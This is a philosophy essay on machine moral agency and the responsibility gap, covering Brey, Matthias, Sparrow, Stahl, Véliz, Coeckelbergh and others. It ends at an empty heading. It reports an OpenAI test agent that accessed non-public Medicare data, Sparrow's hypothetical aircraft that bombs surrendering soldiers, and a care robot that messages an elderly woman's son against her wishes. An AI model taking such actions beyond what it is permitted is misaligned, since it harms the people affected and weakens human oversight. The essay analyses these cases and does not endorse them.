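In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Philip Brey (2014) offers a vocabulary for judging machines without calling them agents. He rejects, among other views, an earlier one of Johnson's, from an unpublished 2004 paper in which she and Thomas Powers called artefacts agents for practical reasons. As Brey explains their account, a speed bump and a pothole both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is a moral agent, because a designer gave it its purpose. Brey replies that a speed bump has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that traffic planners intend the cars to slow down and use the speed bump to slow them.

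Brey judges concepts by whether they highlight what matters without hiding something else that matters. He thinks calling artefacts moral agents fails this test because it hides a difference in how we can deal with people and artefacts. We can argue with a police officer or try to persuade her, but we can only redesign or remove a speed bump.

He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. Factors belong to networks that contain both people and things. A factor can be positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental. For example, the maximum dose programmed into the bedside device is an intentional positive factor relative to the principle that treatment should not injure patients. If the device's alarm sounds so often that nurses stop listening, it is an accidental negative factor that causes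 harm by changing the nurses' behaviour.

Brey allows that some future machines may be able to deliberate about right and wrong. He would call these "quasi-moral agents" because they still could not bear responsibility, and he rejects Floridi and Sanders's proposal to drop responsibility from the definition of a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders also deny that machines are responsible, so the two sides could agree on almost every fact about the bedside device. They disagree about whether the word "agent" helps people find the source of a harm or distracts them from whoever caused it. For a device with fixed rules, Brey's vocabulary seems better, because someone who finds a negative factor will naturally ask who put it there.

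### What there is to judge in one device

Brey's example of such an evaluation is a set of surveillance cameras in a public place. To find out whether they protect people's privacy, an evaluator has to look at the cameras and software, at the operators and the rules they follow, and at the room where the pictures appear and who else can get into it. A hospital could examine the bedside device in the same way. At least these choices would need judging:

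- **Specification:** The engineers chose the sensor, the maximum dose, how fast the pump can change its rate, and what it does when a reading looks impossible.
- **Testing:** The manufacturer chose which patients to test the device on and which faults to simulate, and decided what results were good enough. A regulator then decided whether this evidence was sufficient.
- **Purchase:** The hospital chose this device over its competitors, perhaps because it was cheaper, and decided how much training to pay for.
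- **Supervision:** Managers decided how many patients each nurse would watch, and what a patient could do if she objected to the device. A doctor judged it suitable for this patient and set her target pressure. A nurse attached the sensor and responded to the alarms.
- **Follow-up:** The manufacturer decided which complaints to investigate and how soon to warn other hospitals.

Suppose a patient's sensor slips and gives readings that are too low. The device gives her the drug faster, her real blood pressure rises dangerously, and she has a stroke. If sensors often slip and the engineers included no check for it, they made a bad choice. If the device did sound an alarm but the only nurse was looking after fourteen patients, the fault lies mainly with whoever planned the shift. If the manufacturer had received ten reports of slipping sensors and told nobody, its silence is worse than either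 of these faults. Several people may be at fault, to different degrees.

We can still say that the outcome was bad and that the software used a bad procedure. But on Johnson's view, a judgement about the software is the start of an inquiry into what people did.

### The responsibility gap

Asking who is responsible for what a machine did assumes that somebody had enough control over it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there may be no such person when the machine can learn.

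Matthias uses "control" to mean two of the usual conditions of responsibility together, knowledge and free choice. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has this control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict the results and is responsible for them. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

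No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns by trial and error to adjust to the traffic in a tall building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible value, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The designer also has to permit some errors, because the system needs them to learn. Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without such machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

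Matthias's medical example supports him less well. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss very few cancers and accepted more false alarms as a result. Matthias says that the programmer is not responsible when it tells a healthy person that he has cancer, because the programmer did the best he could. Perhaps he did, but he did not lack control. He knew that some healthy people would get a false diagnosis, and he preferred that error to a missed cancer. Nobody could have known in advance which patients these would be, but we can still ask whether the programmer struck the right balance. Johnson's view is in real difficulty only if nobody could have known that a harm of this *kind* might occur.

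In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI did not malfunction and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the war crime.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. A system that learns may also make choices its programmers did not predict or encourage, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but the comparison becomes less fair the more the aircraft chooses its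 own targets. No one can punish the aircraft either, because punishment requires the kind of suffering that could make us feel sympathy or remorse, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be capable of it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them. Matthias expects society to keep using learning machines and find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow thinks that in war the gap is a reason not to use the machines at all, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

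Sparrow's version uses "autonomy" in a demanding sense, to describe machines whose actions originate in them and reflect their own ends. He grants that existing weapons are more like artillery. His argument therefore does not show that machine autonomy by itself reduces anyone's responsibility. For example, a rescue drone with a broken radio link selects its own site, but its makers are no less responsible for software that ignores the heat camera.

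### Replies to the gap

Johnson's remark about risky behaviour is a partial reply. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, we can still judge the decision to build it or switch it on. Schulzke gives Sparrow a similar reply in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He argues that we can work out who is responsible for autonomous weapons by looking at the military chain of command, where responsibility can be shared.

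These replies work for risks that somebody should have considered, but they do not cover a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a version of the bedside device reads blood pressure through a light sensor on the patient's finger. After the trials, another company starts selling a skin disinfectant that leaves an invisible film that distorts the readings. The engineers tested every disinfectant on sale at the time, and the nurse does everything correctly, but a patient dies. Using the device carried some risk, as all treatment does, but nobody took an unreasonable risk.

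Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that both those who fear the gap and those who try to bridge it have too rigid an idea of responsibility. People respond to harm in many ways besides finding someone culpable, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on a change in behaviour, and they can adapt these responses to machines. This reply does cover unforeseeable harms, since the manufacturer can owe the dead patient's family an explanation, and perhaps compensation, even though it could not have known about the film. But it relies on a broad use of "responsibility", and still leaves nobody responsible for this death in the narrower sense of being a fitting target of blame.

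Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think that several problems have been sharing one name. They distinguish four:

- A culpability gap, when it would be unfair to blame anyone for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap, when the people involved can't understand or explain what the system did and their own part in it.
- A public accountability gap, when citizens can't get an explanation from the public bodies that use the system.
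- An active responsibility gap, when the people who design and use the system are not aware enough of their duties to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to carry them out.

These gaps call for different remedies. Better explanations of a system's outputs help with moral accountability, but a public body can still refuse to release them. Training and clearly assigned duties help with active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no single legal or technical measure is enough. They recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the people, so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

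This division shows how much responsibility remains after an unforeseeable harm. The manufacturer can still work out what the disinfectant did, and the hospital can still tell the public. A manufacturer that takes active responsibility seriously will also keep checking for new products on the wards, so fewer hazards will be unforeseeable. None of this identifies anyone to blame for the first death, and it is not obvious that anyone should be blamed. When a careful doctor's patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have known about, we don't normally blame the doctor. Matthias himself points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

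He still worries that learning machines will make such accidents common. But if they do, people will know, and someone can be held responsible for choosing to keep using the machines. Similarly, if a second patient dies because the manufacturer kept quiet about the first death, it is fair to blame the manufacturer.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In a recent Australian case, OpenAI answered for the actions of an AI agent it was evaluating. On 18 June 2026 the agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company found out about the access in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

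OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

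There was no responsibility gap for the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks and chose when and how to report it. The access is a harder case, since OpenAI says it was unintentional. Kwon nonetheless told the committee that it "should not have happened", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they interact with the internet in a way they are not meant to. The company was able to add this monitoring afterwards, which suggests it could have done so before, although precautions often look more obvious in hindsight.

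The Australian government's language was closer to the view Johnson opposes. A press release from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But the government sought its explanation from the company. Kwon answered for OpenAI as a whole, while Johnson's approach would also require identifying who set up the evaluation and who decided how closely to watch it. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but, as Bot Mutiny notes, did not release the findings. This looks like a small, human-made gap in public accountability.

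The government plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI will probably escape punishment. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the news aggregator HeadTopics, the agent's access broke no current law, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded.

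Whether such an offence would cover unforeseeable harms depends on its defences. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. With a similar defence, a court would judge an AI company by its precautions, much as Johnson recommends, and acquit it if they were adequate. Without one, there would always be somebody to punish, but sometimes for a harm that nobody could have prevented, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

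## The view that a moral decision needs understanding and reasons

Johnson's case against machine agency depends on intentions and freedom, which are hard to detect even in people. Other philosophers say machines lack something more specific, such as a grasp of what is relevant, the ability to act for the right reasons, or feeling. If they are right, the rescue drone did not make a morally right decision when it flew north, and would not have made one even if it had found a family in the flats.

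### Data without meaning

Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, starts from assumptions that should favour machines. He considers only cognitivist ethics, meaning theories on which moral statements can be true or false. On such theories, a moral decision looks like applying true principles to true facts, which computers might do well. A computer could add up benefits and harms for a utilitarian faster than any person. It could also run part of Kant's test, which asks whether a principle would defeat itself if everyone followed it, and it would have no friends to favour. Stahl still concludes that computers are not moral agents:

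1. Anyone who decides morally needs information about the situation and about the norms that apply to it.
2. Information is data with meaning, and grasping the meaning of a situation includes knowing which data are relevant.
3. Computers process data without grasping its meaning.
4. So computers are not moral agents.

Stahl gives the example of a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. We can't say whether he did wrong without knowing more. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, or she asked him to push her, or he wanted a lorry to kill her. A bird may have startled him, or he may have taken drugs that affected his judgement. It could also matter whether she got across safely. Every situation contains endless facts like these, and Stahl says no algorithm can determine in advance which ones matter. People can tell because they are part of the situation and have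 learned from others what matters in it.

Stahl supports the claim that computers don't grasp meaning with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. A computer could understand moral language only after taking part in using and developing it. Stahl thinks this would require a body, emotions and the ability to learn, so that the machine could grow into a community roughly as a child does.

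He does not say that this is impossible. He calls his argument "not a fundamental one" and says it applies to the state of computing at the time, 2004, when machines were very different from today's. He thought it would be quite difficult to show that computers would never understand meaning, but he saw no strong hope that they would do so in the foreseeable future.

Stahl also accepts that what a computer does can have a moral quality, because it can affect people's rights and obligations. He says there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even though they are not moral agents. A hospital can therefore say that the bedside device harmed a patient without supposing that the device understood blood pressure. But Stahl doubts that good effects are enough to make something moral, since a working water tap would then be moral too.

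### Can language models tell what is relevant?

It is hard to test whether a machine grasps meaning, but easier to test whether it can pick out the relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this ability in *Discerning What Matters*. They criticize most tests of moral reasoning for using short stories that contain little besides the morally relevant facts. The writer of such a story has already picked out the relevant facts, which is the part Stahl considers hardest.

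Their first experiment used 12 stories of this usual kind, all from published research. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered the same questions. They had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each feature mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

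For the second experiment, the researchers wanted stories that no model could have seen in training and that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. They selected 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best 12. A new group of 22 members of the public answered the questions, as did professional philosophers, and the researchers used the answers of nine of the philosophers. This time 586 people compared the answers.

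Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores. A language model's score, β, is the logarithm of the odds that its answer beats one from a member of the public, so its chance of winning is e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out relevant features in the published stories, which is a 58% chance of winning. The table converts the other scores for this task in the same way. "No clear difference" means the gap was not statistically significant.

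| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The results for weighing the features were similar. GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude beat the public on the published stories, but no model did on the new ones, where Claude and Gemini did worse than the public. On the new stories, the models were about as good as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. So the models were weak mainly at noticing and weighing what mattered, roughly as Stahl would expect.

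The experiments can't show how much of the drop came from the irrelevant details. The new stories were also unfamiliar, and the models may have done well on the published ones partly because those were in their training data. The human standard also changed between experiments because different people answered. It was fairly high, since the researchers picked the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer.

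The judges are another reason for caution. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers agreed on the winner, but if eight people chose at random, the larger group would still contain about 64% of them on average. The judges also rated the philosophers no higher than the public on any task. This may be because training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or because the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning.

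Even so, the results are evidence against a general claim that computers cannot tell what is relevant. GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama roughly matched hand-picked human answers on unfamiliar stories, though GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the stories. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the failures of Claude and Gemini may not reflect how current systems perform.

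Stahl could still be right that nobody can write an algorithm that specifies in advance which facts are relevant. Nobody wrote one for these models, which learned from an enormous amount of text, including people's arguments about what matters. That is a little like the upbringing Stahl describes, although without a body or a community. He could also say that a model may name the right feature without grasping its meaning. That is possible, but he would need other evidence for it, because his main evidence that computers don't grasp meaning was that they couldn't identify relevant facts.

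### Judgement and the right reasons

A different argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection to these weapons that better engineering could not remove. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought the existing objections tended to be contingent. For example, campaigners said such weapons would not comply with the laws of war, but a sufficiently advanced weapon might comply better than soldiers do.

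One of their two objections is that nobody can codify morality. They argue that moral questions require judgement, which nobody can reduce to a set of rules, and that computers can only follow rules, so we cannot rely on a machine to answer them correctly. They note that even philosophers who believe in moral principles accept the need for judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties, said that when they conflict we can only study the situation until we form a considered opinion.

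The weak point is the claim that computers can only follow rules. A learned classifier does follow rules in the sense that it does arithmetic, but people who say morality can't be codified usually mean that nobody could write down a usable list of principles that gives the right answer every time. A trained network is not a list of principles, and its programmers can't extract one from it. So even if morality can't be codified, a network could still answer most moral questions well, just as people do without a complete list of principles in their heads. Whether any network does so has to be tested by experiment.

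Purves and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even to a machine that always answered correctly:

1. A decision to kill someone is right only if whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action, or having it in mind when deciding.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
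4. So there is always a moral reason against letting a machine decide who dies, even if it would choose exactly as a good soldier would.

They support the demand for right reasons with the case of a racist soldier who fights in a just war and obeys the laws of war, but does so because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Something seems wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier in his place would have killed the same people. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who does what is required but cannot appreciate moral reasons at all, and they think an autonomous weapon is like him. An army may be unable to screen out every sociopath, but they say that recruiting large numbers of sociopaths as a matter of policy would be much worse, and they compare this to deploying autonomous weapons.

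Real armies also contain soldiers who are angry, frightened or prejudiced. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this argument, preferring soldiers for their reasons alone makes sense only if one imagines ideal soldiers. This seems a good reply if hatred is a worse motive than no motive at all, as the example of the two soldiers suggests, since the racist seems worse than the sociopath.

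Purves and colleagues say that their objection always counts against using such weapons but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that the objection has an odd consequence for landmines. If engineers built a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, the objection would apply to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. Purves and colleagues say that we would have to weigh the objection against the civilian lives the improved mine saved.

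The objection would probably carry little weight in that comparison. Almost anyone would want the landmine in Johnson's example to recognise the child and not explode, even if it could not act for reasons. So even if no machine ever decides rightly in the full sense, the number of people machines harm can matter far more. Purves and colleagues also discuss driverless cars, and suggest that asking which movement of a car would lead to a better outcome in an emergency may be more precise than asking what the car should do. We can answer the first question without assuming that the car has reasons.

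### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains the lack of moral reasons by a lack of feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines how zombies would behave morally. They would give to charity and betray their friends about as often as we do, but without compassion or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in a few tasks, such as choosing whom to hire. Her argument is roughly this:

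1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Only a being that cares about something can respond to moral reasons, and only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to help when it sees someone carrying heavy groceries. A kind neighbour might help because the person's arms hurt. Véliz says the robot is following an instruction rather than acting for that reason, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Her more realistic example is an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm can't resign or wonder whether it is right to prey on them.

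Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents are the same category, on the grounds that nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without feeling. This is partly a claim about performance, and the zombies do not support it, because they behave exactly as we do. They would therefore deal with ethical problems as well as we do, so if they are not moral agents, poor performance can't be the reason.

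Her separate argument about performance is that algorithms have to rely on proxies. A programmer who wants a machine not to hurt people might tell it not to make them cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case nobody had thought of. The drone that counts phones has this problem. People use proxies too, as when a nurse judges a patient's pain from his face. But the nurse knows the expression is a sign of pain, so she can ignore it if she learns that his face is partly paralysed. A machine would need similar knowledge, and it is not obvious that this requires having felt pain.

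Much therefore depends on whether caring requires feeling. Véliz calls her view Humean, after David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Many followers of Kant would reject this. Véliz supports her view with the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy, and who seem unable to appreciate morality. They are good evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral understanding. But psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, which is all that Véliz requires for sentience, so they must lack something else, presumably moral emotions. Her argument is also stronger for some moral reasons than for others. Someone who had never felt pain might well not understand why hurting people is bad, but it is less clear that they would fail to understand why miscounting votes is unfair.

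Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either, and that the burden of proof is on those who think algorithms feel. She also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. That was true of the software she discusses, but a language-model agent may change its plan when someone objects in ordinary words. Véliz need not call this persuasion, since a zombie would change its plan too. But in that case, a machine's response to arguments can't be evidence either way about whether it has reasons.

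Véliz can still judge what algorithms do to people, since an algorithm, like a hurricane, can do terrible harm without being an agent. But an algorithm has designers and users, and she worries, as Johnson does, that treating it as a moral agent would let them escape blame. She therefore rejects Floridi and Sanders's distinction between being the source of an action and being responsible for it. On her view, we can say that the college advertisements harmed people and that the colleges were wrong to use them, but not that the algorithm did wrong.

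### Machines built to act on reasons

Some computer scientists have tried to build a machine whose actions depend on reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and learns which actions earn the most. One way to make such a program behave morally is to add rewards for good behaviour. Baum and colleagues object that this requires putting a number on the moral value of every action, and that the program's only justification for rescuing someone would be that it expected a higher total reward.

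Their task takes place on a simple grid. A narrow bridge connects two shores, and the agent has to deliver a package from one to the other as fast as possible. Simulated people wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person into the water.

The agent's moral reasoning uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. Its basic element is the default rule, which links a fact to an obligation but can give way to a more important rule. In this example there are two:

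- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

The rescue rule has priority over the waiting rule. If only one of the two facts is present, only its rule applies. If both are present and the agent can wait and still rescue the person, it must do both. The difficult case is when someone on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person.

To settle this case, the program looks for a set containing exactly those rules whose conditions hold, whose obligations don't contradict the set's own conclusions, and which no higher-priority rule defeats. Only the set containing just the rescue rule qualifies. The set with only the waiting rule fails because the rescue rule defeats that rule. The set with both rules fails because the agent can't wait and rescue at once. The empty set fails because it leaves out the rescue rule, whose condition holds and which nothing defeats.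 A filter that Baum and colleagues call a moral shield then blocks every move that would not begin a rescue, even if the remaining moves involve pushing the other person into the water.

Programmers don't have to supply these rules at the start. When the agent passes a drowning person without helping, a "moral judge" supplies the obligation it violated and the reason for that obligation. The program adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time. The judge can be a human. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame, and responding to the judge's corrections is a very simple version of this.

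Baum and colleagues left testing for later. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version, with a program as the judge. The shield enforces prohibitions, such as not pushing people off the bridge, while a separately trained network takes control during a rescue. She reports that the agent learned its rules from the feedback and followed them, although the experiments also revealed limitations. Her results show that such an agent can work in a small simulation, but not how it would perform in a real flood.

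A practical advantage of building a machine this way is that someone could inspect the inference that actually restricted the grid agent's moves, whereas a language model's explanation may not give the actual cause of its action. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which proposes a later design based on Horty's logic, makes this point by calling such inferences explicit justifications.

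It is harder to say whether the agent acts for a reason or only in accordance with one. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, illustrate the difference with a millionaire politician who gives money to the poor, either out of kindness or for a photograph. They don't think the distinction applies to machines, because a machine can't depart from its algorithm. In their view, a cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, but it would be a mistake to call it honest.

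But the distinction seems to have some use for machines. Suppose one delivery robot stops at the bridge because someone is on it, and another stops there only because its battery is low. Both avoid pushing the person in, but the second would have kept going with a full battery. The grid agent is like the first robot because the person's presence makes it wait, so in this modest sense it acts for a reason. Baum and colleagues also distinguish between an action supported by the reasons the agent has and one supported by the reasons that actually exist. An agent that has never learned the rescue rule might be justified in walking past a drowning person by the reasons it has, but not by the reasons that actually exist.

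The agent does much worse on Stahl's test. The simulation labels the morally relevant facts for it, so the designers have already decided that a person in the water matters and that the colour of the package doesn't. The agent's fixed priority also leaves out facts that could change the right answer, such as how likely the person on the bridge is to drown if the agent pushes him in. Dargasz acknowledges that such probabilities can affect people's intuitions about the case, and discusses the criticism that her approach neglects consequences.

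Véliz would not count even the modest sense as acting for a moral reason. She wrote that for a machine without feelings, values would at most be "items on a list, possibly prioritised", which is almost exactly what this agent has. Dargasz herself says that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense. Purves and colleagues might find it harder to deny that the agent acts for a moral reason, because a stored rule that makes it treat drowning as counting in favour of rescue is at least something like a belief. Whether it is close enough depends on whether a belief is just a state that plays a certain role in producing behaviour, which philosophers of mind still dispute.

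A more serious weakness is that the agent cannot question a correction, so its reasons can only be as good as its judge. If a dishonest judge taught it that a person in the water is a reason to deliver the package faster, the agent would add that rule as readily as the rule about rescue. Children also learn bad lessons from adults, but they can later recognize them as bad.

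## The view that machines have the moral status people's practices give them

Floridi and Sanders, Johnson, and Véliz reach very different conclusions, but they all begin with facts about the machine, such as whether it adapts, forms intentions or feels anything. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think this is the wrong place to start. In their view, a machine's moral status depends on how people perceive it and live with it, so an expert could not discover a care robot's status by taking it apart.

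### Going by appearances

*Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) starts from the problem, also raised by Floridi and Sanders, that nobody can observe another mind. If we needed proof of consciousness and free choice before blaming anyone, we could not blame other people either, yet we do so constantly. A court deciding whether a man was responsible for a killing can't inspect his free will, so it reconstructs the scene and his history with the victim, and judges by how he appears.

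Coeckelbergh calls agency and responsibility ascribed in this way "virtual". The term applies to people as well as machines, and it leaves open what is going on inside them. If a robot appeared to be free, rational, self-conscious and morally sensitive, we would be justified in holding it "virtually" responsible for what it did.

Coeckelbergh's view resembles Floridi and Sanders's theory in that neither requires inner states. But they lower the standard for moral agency to three technical conditions, whereas Coeckelbergh keeps the human standard and asks whether a machine appears to meet it. A hospital thermostat that learns might count as a moral agent under their theory, but it would not under his, because nobody experiences a thermostat as making free choices.

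In 2009, he thought no existing robot met his standard and none was likely to soon. Until one does, he says, we should blame designers and users when something goes wrong, and they must show that they were not responsible. In practice this is close to Johnson's conclusion, but it depends on how machines appear to people, and that has changed. A care robot that runs on a language model can discuss a patient's wishes, raise objections and apologise. Some people may already experience such a robot as a moral agent, at least until they know it better.

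Virtual responsibility could also lead to virtual punishment, which would only require a robot to look unhappy when people scolded it. Coeckelbergh doubts that this would do any good. It might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thinks it would make society less humane.

### Relationships before properties

Gunkel applies a similar approach to moral patienthood. He is interested in home healthcare robots because, unlike factory robots, they may feed and bathe people and keep them company. The usual way to decide whether such a robot is a moral patient is to choose a property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and check whether the robot has it. Gunkel objects that philosophers have never agreed on the property and that nobody can check for it with certainty. He adds that building a robot that really felt pain, in order to prove that robots can have rights,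 might itself wrong the robot.

Gunkel instead adopts a proposal from Coeckelbergh's later work that a robot's moral standing arises in its relationships with people, who relate to it before they know what it is. On this view, people decide together whether the robot belongs to the moral community, and there is no prior fact for them to discover.

Gunkel says experiments have confirmed this. In one, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people work on a task with a robot and then asked them to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot's program was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot, but when it begged them not to do it, they hesitated considerably. This is good evidence that people respond socially to machines regardless of how the machines work internally, but much weaker evidence that the robot had any moral standing. The participants may have been surprised or embarrassed,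 and even sincere concern can be misplaced, as when people feel sorry for a character in a film.

Gunkel finds it unsatisfactory either to treat care robots as tools or to admit them to the moral community, and he declines to choose. If we treat them as tools, we keep rights and responsibilities for human beings, but we also deliberately create a class of servants, which he fears could have devastating consequences for us and others. If we admit them to the moral community, we have to rethink much of what we believe about ethics.

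### Which practices should a machine join?

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the debate about moral agency should address a different question. They reviewed the dispute between the "standard" view, which Johnson defends, and the "functionalist" view of Floridi and Sanders, and found that participants used the main terms so inconsistently that it was often unclear whether they disagreed.

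Behdadi and Munthe argue that this debate is little help to anyone who has to decide what to do with a machine. They propose asking how far people should include the machine in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking whether it is a moral agent. Because this is a moral question, the consequences of a wrong answer can count. They recommend caution, and think it is better to mistakenly treat some things as moral agents than to exclude real ones.

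This precaution is easier to defend for moral patients than for moral agents. If we treat a robot that can suffer as a tool, we may hurt it. But it isn't clear who suffers if we fail to recognise a moral agent that feels nothing, and recognising too many agents also causes problems. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when they clearly aren't, and warn that this can draw blame away from developers and owners. Behdadi and Munthe, however, ask how far to include a machine in our practices, so a hospital could include it in some and exclude it from others.

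### When a care robot tells the family

Suppose Ruth, who is eighty and lives alone, has a care robot that reminds her to take her heart medicine. One evening she refuses the medicine because it makes her dizzy. She understands the risk. The robot messages her son about the refusal, although she never agreed to this.

For Coeckelbergh, whether Ruth can hold the robot responsible depends largely on how it appears to her. If it is a box with a flashing light, she will probably see the message as an automatic alert and be angry with whoever set it up. If it talks to her every day, says that it is worried about her, and tells her afterwards that it thought hard before contacting her son, she may feel that it betrayed her. To the extent that it appears to have weighed her wishes against her safety, she would be justified in holding it virtually responsible. If it falls short of that, the designers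 and the son are responsible for the message.

Gunkel would ask what the robot had become to Ruth. If it had bathed her for a year and she confided in it, telling her that it is only a tool would not address what upset her. He would also ask what she owes the robot if she now wants to wipe its memory. His approach does not answer these questions.

Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is more practical because Ruth's family can consider one practice at a time. The family might decide that Ruth should be able to tell the robot things in confidence, and that it should explain itself when she asks. They might also decide that nobody should accept the robot's apology in place of the manufacturer's. They could make these decisions without agreeing on whether the robot is a moral agent.

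But these approaches don't determine whether the robot should have sent the message. That depends on facts such as whether Ruth had agreed to it and how dangerous it was to miss a dose. A visiting nurse who told the son without permission might have done wrong for the same reasons. It is useful for Ruth to know whom she can hold accountable, but she also needs an explanation of what would have been right.

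### Must a moral agent also be a patient?

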